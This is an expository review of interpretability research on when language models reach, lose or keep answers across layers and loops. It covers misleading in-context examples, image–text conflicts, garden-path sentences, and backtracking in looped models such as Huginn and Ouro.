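If late layers make answers worse after misleading text, a system could stop the model earlier. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, confirmed on eight classification tasks that newer Llama models given false examples are most accurate at an intermediate layer. Their system reads the answer after each layer and stops as soon as the leading option's probability passes a threshold. If no layer reaches the threshold, the system uses the answer the model gives without the examples.

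To choose the threshold, they use questions with known answers and compute

loss = error with the examples − error without them

The loss is 1 if the examples made a right answer wrong, −1 if they made a wrong answer right, and 0 otherwise. The method picks a threshold that should, with high probability, keep the average loss on new questions below a chosen limit.

Earlier methods treated every negative loss as zero. This ignored any improvement the examples made to an answer, so the methods stopped later than necessary. Wynn and colleagues instead rescale the loss to run from 0 to 1. With a limit of 0.05, their system ran 53% fewer layers on average than the older approach. The limit applies to the average loss across helpful and misleading prompts together, and the average for misleading prompts alone sometimes exceeded it.

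In the very early layers, the models were often highly confident and wrong, so Wynn and colleagues did not let them stop before layer 16 of 32. The answers worth keeping come from the middle layers, after the model has processed the question but before the false labels dominate.

Even stopping at that band of layers doesn't always undo the effect of bad text. In a reading task with a different model, T5-Large, the system ignored the passage on 3.0% of the questions with a misleading passage and 0.9% of those with a helpful one. When it ignored a misleading passage, its answer without the passage beat the early answer on 71% of the questions. No layer was confident in these cases, so they are weak evidence about typical questions.

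### Text that overrides an image

A vision-language model shown a red car together with the statement that the car is blue will often answer "blue". In *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one behind the car-wash benchmark) tested whether such models fail to detect the red or lose it later. They built 5,969 questions in which a text contradicts the image, but analyzed only those that a model had answered correctly five times out of five when the text agreed with the image. At each layer they measured the gap, treating the image's answer as the right answer and the text's as the shortcut answer.

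In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the average gap on questions the model got wrong was positive in the early and middle layers and turned negative in the late layers. On questions it got right, the gap stayed positive throughout.

Li and colleagues also located the layer at which each prediction changed most abruptly. Across this layer, the gap moved in the text's favor in 85% of the failures, and in the image's favor in 89% of the successes with a contradicting text. These percentages partly follow from how the groups are defined. A failure ends with the text's answer ahead, so unless the text led by as much from the start, the gap has to move in its favor at some layer. The early lead of the image's answer is more informative, but it is an average and comes from a direct reading of the hidden states, which has all the problems of the logit lens.

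The next step was to restore the lost answer. The correction has no access to the right answers, so it looks for a prediction that was confident at the abrupt change and then faded:

weight = confidence at the change × (1 − share that survives to the end)

Suppose "red" has a probability of 0.8 at the change and 0.2 at the end. Its probability has fallen by three quarters, so the weight is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The final scores are then 60% of the scores at the change plus 40% of those at the end. If "red" had stayed at 0.8, the weight would be 0 and the scores at the end would be left as they were.

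This correction raised LLaVA-1.6's accuracy on the conflicting questions from 42.4% to 49.5%, and that of the stronger Qwen3-VL from 75.6% to 77.4%. Taking the earlier scores from a fixed layer, 75% of the way through, raised LLaVA-1.6 only to 45.9%, so the best layer to use varies between questions. The gains show that at least some usable answers are present before the final layer. But the correction fixed only about one in eight of LLaVA-1.6's errors. Some of the remaining errors were on questions the model couldn't answer reliably even with an accurate text, and the method may miss others.

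The correction also improved results on a test of identifying whether an object is in a picture, which included no contradicting text. Li and colleagues suggest that late overriding may happen even without conflicting text, but mixing in earlier scores could also help for some unrelated reason.

Models can also get such questions wrong without late overriding. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) examines 73 sound clips that a model identified correctly from the audio but incorrectly from its own written caption. For most of these clips, when the model was given the caption, the wrong concept became dominant early and stayed dominant. This makes sense because the captions had left out the decisive sound, so the later layers had no information to correct the answer, whereas the image of the red car stays available to the model throughout.

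### A meaning that arrives too late

The shortcut answer sometimes persists even when the text contains the decisive information. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) give the example of John, who is going fishing and walks over to the bank. Asked whether he can make an ATM transaction, a model may answer yes, as if "bank" meant a financial institution.

They explain such errors by the order of steps inside the model. The hidden state at "bank" represents a riverbank only after it takes in "fishing". Meanwhile, the positions in the question read from that state to work out an answer. If they read it in layer 12, but "fishing" doesn't affect it until layer 15, they pick up the more common meaning. The state becomes correct three layers later, but by then those positions have stopped reading it. Programmers call this a *race condition*, an error that arises when two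 processes run in parallel and the result depends on which finishes first.

Lepori and colleagues wrote prompts with a cue, a subject and a yes/no question, and added up to five unrelated sentences from Wikipedia to make the task harder. One set used words with two meanings. Another renamed a country's capital, for example calling Egypt's capital Beirut, and a third gave the gender of someone with a stereotyped profession. Each prompt came with two questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and the model had to get both right, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. The unrelated sentences sharply lowered accuracy in all three sets.

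Three findings from Gemma-2-9B support the idea that the model reads context in only a limited range of layers. Attention from the question to the subject peaked in the middle layers. In the logit lens, questions the model would get right looked the same as those it would get wrong until the middle of the network, and the final answer became visible around layer 20. Most importantly, Lepori and colleagues blocked attention to the cue in five layers at a time, which lowered accuracy in the first half of the network but made no difference in the second. Blocking attention to the unrelated sentences raised accuracy, again only in the first half.

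The account also requires the state at "bank" to lag in reaching the right meaning when the model errs. Lepori and colleagues transplanted that state into another prompt and had the model describe it. Unrelated sentences made the right meaning appear later, and the descriptions were generally less accurate for questions the model went on to get wrong.

The answer position settled on a wrong answer once, using a word the model hadn't finished interpreting. This differs from a harmful revision, in which the position holds the right answer and then loses it. More layers after that point wouldn't help. A lens or a transplant applied at the word "bank" can therefore reveal the right meaning in a model that still answers as if John had gone to withdraw money.

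The closed window seems to conflict with the finding that late attention heads in GPT-J still changed answers after layer 16. The models differ, but so does the information needed at the answer position. A false label can be copied from the example to the answer in one step, while the fishing cue has to pass through "bank" first, which takes two steps in the right order. Late attention may well be able to make the one-step copy but not complete the two-step route, though nobody has compared them in the same model.

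### Layers that cancel their neighbors

Corrections between adjacent layers are much more frequent. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vector each layer adds with the vector the next layer adds. They measured *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For unrelated random vectors of 4,096 numbers, it is nearly always within a few hundredths of zero. In five of seven model families, the average for adjacent layers was about −0.2, and in some cases −0.4. The vectors added by layers further apart did not show this opposition.

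A layer can respond to what the previous layer added. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's vector, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they shrank it, the opposition weakened. The cancellation is also selective, since the next layer removes almost exactly what the previous one added along some directions but adds more of the same along others.

Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer adds several candidates and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At the "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might add hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next would remove the wrong ones. They say they have not tested this. In its favor, cancellation is most frequent for numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on the surrounding text, and it becomes more frequent later in a long document.

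Opposing vectors don't imply a change of answer, because the gap between two candidates depends on only one direction in the hidden state, the difference between their rows in the output matrix. For example, if a hidden state has just two numbers and the second is the right answer's lead over the shortcut, one layer might add (3, 2) and the next (−1, 1). The cosine similarity of these updates is about −0.2, the typical value in these models, yet the right answer's lead grows by 2 and then by another 1. The second layer cancels only part of the first number, which doesn't affect the choice.

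The cancellation is also too common to be a sign that the model has revised its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, it occurs about 8 to 12 times for a typical token, including tokens with no competing answers. It is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, while the late losses described above mostly happen after that.

In GPT-2, late layers can spoil an answer without systematic cancellation. Patrawala and colleagues found no such cancellation in the GPT-2 family, but when Halawi and colleagues removed the late attention from its largest version, accuracy after false examples still rose from 42.0% to 46.1%. The question about Illinois could be used to test whether cancellation contributes to revisions in other models. The test would measure how much of what each layer cancels lies along the direction that separates "Springfield" from "Chicago", and whether that share is larger than on a control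 item.

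## Sentences that mislead partway through

"The old man the boat" means that old people are crewing the boat, with "the old" as the subject and "man" as the verb. The sentence looks like a mistake at first because "the old man" seems to refer to an elderly man, and most readers expect a verb to follow. The next word is "the", which nearly rules out that reading. The sentence could still continue as something like "The old man the boat belonged to", but the full stop after "boat" rules that out.

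"The boy fed the chicken smiled" misleads for longer. Up to "chicken", it seems to be a complete sentence in which a boy gives a chicken some food. But "smiled" needs a subject, and only "the boy" fits, so "fed the chicken" must describe him. The sentence means that the boy who was fed the chicken smiled.

Psycholinguists call these *garden-path sentences*. Each one works as a conflict item, and its control is the same sentence with the missing words put back ("The boy who was fed the chicken smiled").

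In the question about Illinois, the model has all the words before it starts on the answer, but in a sentence that misleads partway through, the decisive word comes late. A model that changes its reading at "smiled" is reacting to new evidence as well as computing further, so the change doesn't count as a revision. It is more useful to ask what happens to the first reading after the contrary evidence arrives.

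Garden-path sentences mislead models too. *Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of a word's probability, so unexpected words have high surprisal. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) reports that in one type of garden-path sentence, GPT-2's surprisal at the decisive words is about 4 bits higher than in the unambiguous version, which makes them about 16 times less probable. People slow down even more than such figures predict. High surprisal means that the model expected something else, but it doesn't show whether the model goes on to understand the sentence.

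### What a left-to-right model can't rewrite

In most current language models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so adding "smiled" doesn't change the hidden states at "boy", "fed" and "chicken". Any correction must happen in the layers at "smiled" or at later positions. Those positions can still attend to the old states, which the model computed when the boy seemed to be feeding the chicken.

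Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, built a parser without this limit. It calculates a probability for every possible sentence structure after "The old man", then recalculates them all after "The old man the". It can therefore relabel "man" from noun to verb after reading the next word. The size of the overall shift in these probabilities predicted human reading times on garden-path sentences better than surprisal did.

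A left-to-right model can partly compensate by representing more than one reading of an ambiguous word. If the state at "man" represents both a noun and a verb, later positions can use whichever turns out to be right.

### Two readings at once

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, tested whether models do this. They studied the very small Pythia-70m and the larger Gemma-2-2b on 72 sentence openings of three types.

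| Opening | First reading | Reading if the next word is "was" |
|---|---|---|
| After the politician signed the bill | He signed the bill | He signed something, and the bill was … |
| The guitarist knew the song | He knew the song | He knew that the song was … |
| The woman brought the mail | She brought the mail | The woman to whom someone brought the mail was … |

Changing the verb removes the ambiguity. "After the politician rejected the bill" allows only the first reading, and "After the politician arrived the bill" only the second. Hanna and Mueller compared the probability of a comma or full stop, which fits the first reading, with that of "was", which fits the second. Pythia-70m assigned more probability to the first reading in the sentences about the politician and the woman, but to the second in those about the guitarist. Both probabilities were low in the sentences about the woman,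 so Hanna and Mueller left that type out of their later analyses. "The boy fed the chicken smiled" is of the same type, so their main results don't directly cover it.

To find out what drives the preference, they used *sparse autoencoders*. These rewrite a vector x from inside the model as a long list f, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuild x from the list:

f = ReLU(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂)

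x ≈ W₂f + b₁

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each autoencoder for Pythia-70m has 32,768 entries, called *features*. People can often tell what a feature responds to by looking at the texts that activate it most.

A feature matters if setting it to zero changes the model's preference, m = p(comma or full stop) − p("was"). Running the model again for each feature would take too long, so Hanna and Mueller estimated the effect by multiplying the feature's activation by the slope of m, averaged over several values between zero and the actual activation. In Pythia-70m, this method selected 65 features for the politician sentences and 155 for the guitarist sentences. Most features in the early layers detected single words, such as "the", while many in the later layers detected subjects, objects or the ends of clauses.

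Hanna and Mueller then changed these features directly. At "bill", they turned the subject features on and the object features off, and they moved the end of the clause from "bill" back to "signed". This made Pythia-70m prefer "was". The opposite change in the guitarist sentences made it prefer the first reading, while changing the same number of random features had no effect. The features therefore influence the choice, but they aren't the whole mechanism. The selected features scored 3.48 for the politician and 0.20 for the guitarist on a measure that equals 1 when they reproduce the full model's preference.

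The model favours one reading of an ambiguous opening but still represents the other. Features for both readings were active in these openings. On average, more than half of the features for each reading were active, so the model can't have represented only one reading in some sentences and only the other in the rest. Classifiers trained to predict grammatical relations from the hidden states also gave both readings a moderate probability in every layer but the last.

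### Similarity between phrases

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary sparse autoencoders are badly suited to such sentences because they treat each position as independent of the others. Their alternative, *temporal feature analysis*, splits a hidden state into a part that can be predicted from earlier positions and a part that is new at the current position, and requires only the new part to be sparse.

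The researchers had GPT-5 write 50 garden-path sentences like "The old man the boat" and made 50 control versions like "The sailors man the boat". For each sentence, they averaged Gemma-2-2B's features over the subject ("the old"), the verb ("man") and the object ("the boat"), and measured the cosine similarity between the averages. They reasoned that if the state at the verb holds all possible readings, its similarity to the subject should be about the same in both kinds of sentence, and its similarity to the object should be higher. The similarities barely differed between garden-path and control sentences for the predictable part, but differed a lot for ordinary sparse features and for the new part.

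Lubana and colleagues take this as a sign that the predictable part captures the correct reading. However, a part that ignored grammar would also look the same in both kinds of sentence. Similarity can show that two phrases share content, but not that this content is "man is a verb" or that the model uses it. The state at "man" is also fixed before the model processes "the boat", so a strong link between the states at "man" and "boat" can't mean that the model revised its reading of "man". It might mean that the state at "boat" drew on the state at "man", or only that both contain the same general context. To find out which, one would have to change the predictable part and see whether the model continued the sentence differently, as Hanna and Mueller did with their features. Lubana and colleagues leave systematic tests of this kind to future work.

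### Repair, reanalysis or neither

Psychologists disagree about whether people patch their first analysis of a garden-path sentence or start again. Hanna and Mueller turned the two possibilities into definitions that can be tested in a model:

- In *repair*, positions at or after the decisive word rely on features that the model has already computed for a particular reading, such as "chicken is an object". They may select some of these features and ignore others.
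- In *reanalysis*, those positions rely only on neutral features, such as which words occurred and whether they were nouns or verbs. They may then build new features for the correct reading.

The test used questions about complete sentences. For the sentence about the boy and the chicken, the questions would be "Did the boy smile?" (yes) and "Did the boy feed the chicken?" (no). Pythia-70m scored 50% because it tended to give the same answer to every question. Gemma-2-2b scored 83.3% on the guitarist type and 70.9% on the politician type, so Hanna and Mueller continued with Gemma alone.

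They found neither repair nor reanalysis. The features that mattered for the answers barely overlapped with those that mattered for the next word (0% for one type and 0.2% for the other). Turning the earlier subject and object features up or down hardly changed Gemma's accuracy, which is evidence against repair. The features behind the answers weren't new grammatical ones either. Many simply promoted "yes" or "no", including some that respond to phrases like "Of course".

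This finding is about how one small model answers questions, and it may not apply to what happens when the model reads "smiled". A model could work out the right structure there, continue the sentence correctly, and still use a cruder method to answer a later question. Hanna and Mueller also say they can't rule out that their method missed reanalysis features. Gemma could have scored 70.9% without much grasp of grammar, since a model that got every easy question right would need only 42% on the misleading ones to reach that score.

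### What the abandoned reading leaves behind

Later work suggests that models do keep using the first reading, but for a different purpose. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) examines the sentence that follows a garden-path sentence. People who have just read a garden-path sentence are slightly more likely to give the next verb an object, as if the abandoned structure were still active.

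Ding gave 22 models a sentence from one of these four versions:

| | Verb that can take an object | Verb that can't |
|---|---|---|
| No comma | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. |
| Comma | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. |

Only the top left version leads the reader to think that the man hunted the deer. A new sentence followed, such as one that began "While the nurse washed". Ding measured whether the model preferred to make "the baby" the object, with the comma after "baby", or to start a new clause, with the comma after "washed":

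preference = log p("washed the baby,") − log p("washed, the baby")

The effect of the abandoned reading is then

residue = (hunted − slept, without comma) − (hunted − slept, with comma)

where each word stands for the average preference after that version. The subtractions remove the general effects of the verb and of the missing comma.

The residue was positive in all 22 models and averaged 0.72, which roughly doubles the odds that the model treats "the baby" as an object. That average is about three quarters of the effect of a sentence in which the deer really is the object. Most of the effect disappeared when Ding replaced "the deer" with "they", which can't be an object. If the models had instead learned that this writer leaves out commas, the effect should not have changed.

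To locate the residue, Ding replaced hidden states with states from other versions of the sentence. In the two largest models tested this way, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, replacing the states at "the deer" removed almost all of the residue. The models had computed those states before processing "ran". The states from "ran" onwards carried the corrected reading and separately made the models less surprised by another garden-path sentence. Both readings therefore remain in the context at different positions, and the models can use either when processing later text.

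These results limit how far Hanna and Mueller's "neither" applies, but don't contradict it. Later positions do rely on features of a particular reading, which is half of Hanna and Mueller's definition of repair, but they rely on the wrong reading and don't correct it. Ding's work is a new single-author preprint, though it covers many models and Ding fixed the main predictions in advance.

### Misreadings that survive the whole sentence

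Asking a model questions partway through a sentence shows how slowly its answers change. In *Incremental Comprehension of Garden-Path Sentences by Large Language Models*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) split 24 sentences into five chunks each. The first three chunks of one sentence were "While the man hunted", "the deer" and "that was brown and graceful". The fourth was "ran", which shows that "the deer" is not the object of "hunted". After each chunk, they asked GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Flan-T5 and RoBERTa whether the man hunted the deer, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

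Three of the four models favored "yes" before "ran" appeared, and all four favored it afterwards. When Li and colleagues put a comma after "hunted", only LLaMA-2 ended up favoring "no" overall. It still favored "yes" until it reached "ran", although the comma had already shown that "the deer" wasn't the object of "hunted". Its early "yes" more likely came from inferring that a man hunting near a deer is hunting the deer than from misreading the grammar.

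Li and colleagues also trained a simple linear method to extract a sentence diagram from the hidden states. By the end of the sentence, the diagram had shifted correctly in 4 of the 24 sentences for GPT-2 and in 11 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa reads in both directions, so it can use "ran" to update its state at "deer", but the two models also differ in other ways. Some attention heads linked "deer" more strongly with "ran" than with "hunted", but the model doesn't necessarily rely on them. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that grammatical information can take other routes when the heads that specialize in it are disrupted.

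### People and models on the same questions

A larger comparison separates a misreading from a reasonable guess. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, varied the sentences in three ways:

- "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted" has the same meaning but no garden path.
- "While the man hunted the child ran into the woods" keeps the garden path but makes the misreading implausible.
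- "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly" has a verb that is complete without an object, since a boy who washed presumably washed himself.

Each participant saw one sentence, word by word, and then had five seconds to answer one question. People answered 95.4% of the simple questions correctly ("Did the deer run into the woods?") but only 37.0% of those about the misreading ("Did the man hunt the deer?"). The researchers gave the same questions to models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families. The best, o1-preview, averaged 78%, followed by Gemma-27B at 74%. The comparison favors the models because they still had access to the whole sentence when they answered.

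The scoring counts "yes" as wrong, but Amouyal and colleagues point out that the accurate answer is "not necessarily", since the man may well have been hunting that deer. People often answered "yes" even when the order of the clauses gave them no reason to misread the sentence. When the object was plausible, reordering the clauses had an effect just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065), while replacing the deer with a child had a clear and larger effect. Much of the apparent misreading is therefore a guess based on the words alone.

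Guessing doesn't explain all the errors. For the boy and the dog, "yes" is wrong, and the order of the clauses made a very clear difference. Many of the models showed the same pattern. When the task was to split each sentence into two, as in "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods," the models also made more mistakes with garden-path sentences than with reordered ones, and almost all of them split more than 90% of the reordered sentences correctly. Some of the errors may come from copying "hunted the deer" as a block, but plausible guesses about hunting don't explain them well, because the model had to restate the sentence.

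*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, tested 31 models on four types of garden-path sentence and three other difficult structures. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-5 correctly answered 46.8% of the questions about garden-path sentences and 93.7% of those about the other structures. People scored 25.8% and 32.4%, respectively. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that the other structures mainly strain memory, which models have plenty of, whereas a garden-path sentence requires dropping an earlier interpretation.

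At the high setting, GPT-5 gained between 29 and 55 percentage points on each garden-path type. Smaller models often got worse when they reasoned at length, and Qwen-0.6B lost at least 28 points on every type. GPT-5 may have recovered the right structure, or it may have taken the questions more literally and stopped answering "yes" when something was only likely. If the second explanation is right, it should also have answered "no" more often to questions about the reordered sentences.

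### When the second reading never arrives

A model may also fail to find the correct structure at all. *Are Larger Language Models Better at Disambiguation?* (Cao and Schuler, 2025) tested this by having models continue sentences instead of answering questions. One opening was "The householder told the builder that he had arranged to pay that the bill". At first, "that he had arranged to pay" seems to be what the householder said, but the second "that" shows that it identifies the builder and that the message is about the bill. A model that has parsed this correctly will write something like "was fair", while one that hasn't may write "in two weeks", which leaves the sentence ungrammatical.

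Cao and Schuler sampled 50 continuations for each of 30 openings, using models from GPT-2 to Llama-2. The larger models produced fewer grammatical continuations. A second experiment suggests why. After the faulty opening "The householder had arranged to pay that the bill", larger models tended to keep the first structure and continue as if the extra "that" were a typing error, while smaller ones tended to disregard the beginning and start a new clause. The smaller models may therefore have scored better because they used less of the preceding text, not because their grammar was better. A third test with a different method found only a weak trend in the same direction, and it is unknown whether the pattern holds for newer and larger models.

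Each of the three explanations of a wrong answer thus fits some sentences. After "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", a "yes" is largely a plausible guess, because people and many models often give it even when the sentence doesn't mislead them. After "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", a lingering first reading explains the error better. Ding's residue supports this, since it appears in sentences about different people and animals, where a guess about the first sentence would not help. A failure to parse fits the householder sentences best. It is less likely in models whose states after the decisive word already encode the correct reading, but a model can have that reading available and still answer from an earlier state. Replacing the states at "the dog" with those from the version with a comma, and asking whether the boy washed the dog, would test this directly.

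## Changes of answer in looped models

Looped models largely avoid the problem of hidden states in the wrong format, because the state at the end of every loop can be decoded by the same output layers as the final state. Most of the evidence comes from Huginn and from Ouro, a family of looped models from ByteDance and several universities. Huginn's loops work quite differently from Ouro's.

### Two kinds of loop

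Huginn's first two layers turn the question into a set of vectors, e. The loop itself starts from random numbers, and its four layers, R, receive e again on every pass:

s₀ = random numbers

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

pᵢ = softmax(C(sᵢ))

Here C is the last two layers and the output matrix, and pᵢ is the prediction after loop i. Huginn's developers trained the model with a random number of loops, averaging 32, and scored only the final prediction, so the last layers were presumably trained on few runs of only one or two loops.

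Ouro repeats its whole stack of 24 or 48 layers, normally four times. The question enters only before the first loop, so later loops have nothing but the hidden states to work from. As Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, the output matrix makes a prediction after every loop, and training scores all of them. A small added component, the *exit gate*, estimates after each loop whether the model should stop. For one token, the training loss is

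loss = Σ q(t) · (−log pₜ(correct token)) − β · H(q)

where q(t) is the probability of stopping after loop t, H(q) measures how evenly those probabilities spread over the loops, and β sets the weight of that term. Without it, training would push the gate towards always using the last loop. In use, the model stops once the accumulated probability of stopping reaches a threshold. If the gate gives 0.2 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second, the total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 stops the model after loop 2.

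These readings are reliable only at the end of a loop. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) read Huginn's state after each of its four repeated layers while it worked on arithmetic questions. After the fourth layer, decoding the state with the model's own last layers gave digits such as "6" and "5", while decoding it with the output matrix alone gave words like "unity" and "friendships". After the first layer, the output matrix alone gave digits and the last layers gave words like "clarification". Reading all four layers in sequence would therefore make the answer seem to appear and vanish in every loop, even if the model's preference never changed.

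Ouro shows the same pattern. Wang and Reid (2026) report in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* that readings at the ends of earlier loops matched Ouro's final top token up to 92% of the time, while readings one layer before the end of the computation matched it only 71% of the time.

### Thirty loops on 260 questions

Cui and Ye's starfish question belongs to a set of 260 four-choice questions about facts, definitions, logic and arithmetic, some of them deliberately misleading. Each question had three sets of options. In the base set, the wrong options were plausible and related to the question. In the easy set, they were obviously unrelated. The third set had no right answer. Cui and Ye ran Huginn for 30 loops on each version, with the options in 25 random orders, so that a preference for one position, such as the first, would not decide the result.

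An instance counted as *backtracking* if one option led for at least three loops in a row, then a different option led for at least three in a row and became the final answer. For example, an instance would count if "fish" led from loop 5 to loop 9 and "echinoderm" led from loop 12 to the end. The three-loop minimum fits the requirement that a revision be lasting, though the rule sets no minimum for the size of the lead.

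By this rule, Huginn backtracked in 32% of the instances with plausible wrong options. Cui and Ye also ranked the wrong options by how similar they were in meaning to the question, using the cosine similarity of sentence vectors. The model abandoned the most similar wrong option in 72% of the backtracking events, the next most similar in 22%, and the least similar in 6%. It switched to the right answer in 52% of the events. Accuracy was 34% higher on instances with backtracking than on the rest.

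Cui and Ye conclude that Huginn first matches options to the question by surface similarity and then corrects itself after a deeper assessment. The starfish example fits this explanation, but the figures support less of it than they seem to.

### What the backtracking figures can support

The right chance level for the 72% is 33%, because the three shares cover only wrong options and add up to 100%. Cui and Ye use 25%, because each question has four options. The observed share is more than double either figure, so there is still a preference for the most similar option.

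Because the percentages sum to 100%, either Huginn never changed a right answer to a wrong one, or the percentages leave out the cases in which it did. The first would be surprising, since Huginn gets many of these questions wrong. If the cases were left out, the number of harmful revisions is unknown.

A model that switches from a wrong option to one of the other three at random will land on the right one a third of the time. Huginn did better, at 52%, but it ended on a wrong answer in nearly half of the events.

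The 34% advantage is probably relative, not a difference in percentage points. The adopted answer is by definition the final one, so accuracy in the backtracking instances should be about 52%. A 34-point advantage would leave the other instances at 18%, which is worse than guessing. If the advantage is relative, their accuracy is about 39% (52 ÷ 1.34), which is plausible. Cui and Ye don't report absolute accuracies, so these figures are a reconstruction.

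Even if the 13-point gap is real, it doesn't show that changing the answer helped, because it compares different instances. The instances where Huginn's answer is wrong from the start and never changes may be the hardest ones for it. It would be better to compare the answers just before and just after the switch in the same instances.

The claim that the model adapts to difficulty also contains a slip. Cui and Ye counted exploration as over once the Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive predictions stayed at or below 0.01 for three loops. Exploration lasted 54% more loops with plausible wrong options than with unrelated ones (15.4 versus 10). In the abstract, they say that implausible options shorten exploration by 54%, but the reduction is 35%. The divergence is also measured over the whole vocabulary, so it can register changes among tokens that aren't options.

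The larger problem is that an option close in meaning to the question may attract the model through a surface cue, but is also likely to be the strongest competitor on any reasonable assessment. A person who half remembers the biology of starfish would hesitate between "echinoderm" and something like "mollusc", not "teapot". If the model rates two options almost equally, the eventual runner-up will sometimes lead for three loops before it falls behind. Similarity would then identify a strong competitor, and the switch could be explained without a shortcut.

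Cui and Ye's data could help separate the two explanations. If Huginn's final errors on items where it never backtracks also fall on the most similar wrong option about 72% of the time, that option attracts the model throughout, not just in early loops. Control items in which the most similar option is the right one would be an even better test. On these items, a model that follows similarity early and checks it later should favor the right answer from the start. The easy set can't replace them, because it removes the misleading similarity and all strong wrong options at the same time.

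### Repairs, losses and moves between wrong answers

Another study of Huginn does count the right answers that the model lost. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, took 128 questions each from MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and compared the option letter that led after a given loop with the letter after loop 32. These are the changes from loop 4 onwards:

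| | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 24 | 23 |
| Right to wrong | 7 | 27 |
| Wrong to another wrong letter | 30 | 51 |
| No change | 67 | 27 |

On MMLU, the later loops raised accuracy from 21% to 34%. On ARC-Challenge, Huginn lost slightly more right answers than it gained, and about half of the changes were from one wrong answer to another. Agreement with the final answer is therefore a poor proxy for correctness, as Luo and Yu conclude from these counts.

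Huginn's ARC-Challenge results look a lot like guessing. It ended with 27 of the 128 questions right, or 21%, below the 25% expected from random answers. Of the 74 wrong answers that it changed, 23 became right, close to the one third expected from switching letters at random. On MMLU, 24 of the 54 wrong answers that it changed became right, or 44%.

Scoring answers by letter may explain this. When Luo and Yu instead scored the full text of each option, on 32 other questions in four different orders, Huginn got 49% right on ARC-Challenge. A model that can't reliably match its preferred option to a letter may change letters while still preferring the same option. Cui and Ye's backtracking rate could depend on this choice of scoring method, but they don't state whether they scored letters or texts. The two studies also measure different things, since Luo and Yu compare answers at two points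 and don't require either answer to have led for several loops.

Luo and Yu also tested whether later loops tend to overturn early favourites. They took the four options' score changes between an intermediate loop and the end, and reassigned them among the options in all 24 possible ways. If the changes were unrelated to which option was ahead, the leader should stay ahead about as often with the real assignment as with the shuffled ones. It stayed ahead less often with the real assignment, in 78% of cases compared with 82% on MMLU, and in 70% compared with 77% on ARC-Challenge. Later loops in Huginn therefore seem to shift scores against the current leader.

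This isn't necessarily error correction. Huginn starts from random numbers, so an option may lead early partly by luck and then tend to lose that lead as the effect of the random start fades. The additional changes were also not all repairs. On MMLU, they were mostly repairs and moves between wrong answers. On ARC-Challenge, they included as many losses as repairs (1.7 percentage points each), plus 3.6 points of moves between wrong answers.

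### Why more loops help on average

Stopping after the first loop makes most looped models less accurate. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, tested four families of looped models on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. Average accuracy was 4.0 to 23.7 points lower after one loop than after the final loop. On ARC-Challenge, the option to which Huginn gave the highest likelihood after the first loop differed from its final choice on 51% of the questions, compared with 7% after the sixteenth loop.

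The more interesting part of the study is an attempt to push the answer further in the direction the loops had taken it. For each token, Liu and colleagues computed

new score = final score + ω · (final score − score after loop 1)

Suppose "fish" has a score of 2.0 after the first loop and 1.9 at the end, while "echinoderm" rises from 1.0 to 1.8. "Fish" still has the higher score. With ω = 0.5, "fish" gets 1.85 and "echinoderm" gets 2.2, so the answer changes to the option whose score was rising.

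This raised Huginn's accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 37.6% to 39.5%, and the average over the seven benchmarks rose for every model. A negative ω, which moves the answer back towards the first loop, lowered accuracy. The gains came almost entirely from questions where the top answers were nearly tied. In four models, accuracy rose by 6.4 to 13.3 points on the least confident fifth of the ARC-Challenge questions, and by at most 0.4 points on the most confident fifth.

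The loops mostly move close decisions toward the correct answer, but sometimes not far enough to change the model's choice. This is good evidence that later computation is useful. It doesn't show that the answer the model first favoured was a shortcut, because the same formula would also improve an ordinary weak guess.

### Loops that overwrite a right prediction

An extra loop can raise average accuracy while making some correct predictions wrong. In *Think-at-Hard*, Fu, You and colleagues (2025) converted a small Qwen model into a two-loop model of Ouro's design and had it predict each next token in worked solutions to mathematics, science and programming problems. The second loop turned 8.7% of all predictions from wrong to right and 2.1% from right to wrong, so accuracy rose from 73.1% to 79.7%. They call the changes from right to wrong *latent overthinking*. A prediction counts as wrong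 whenever it differs from the token in the reference text, so some of these changes may be harmless differences in wording.

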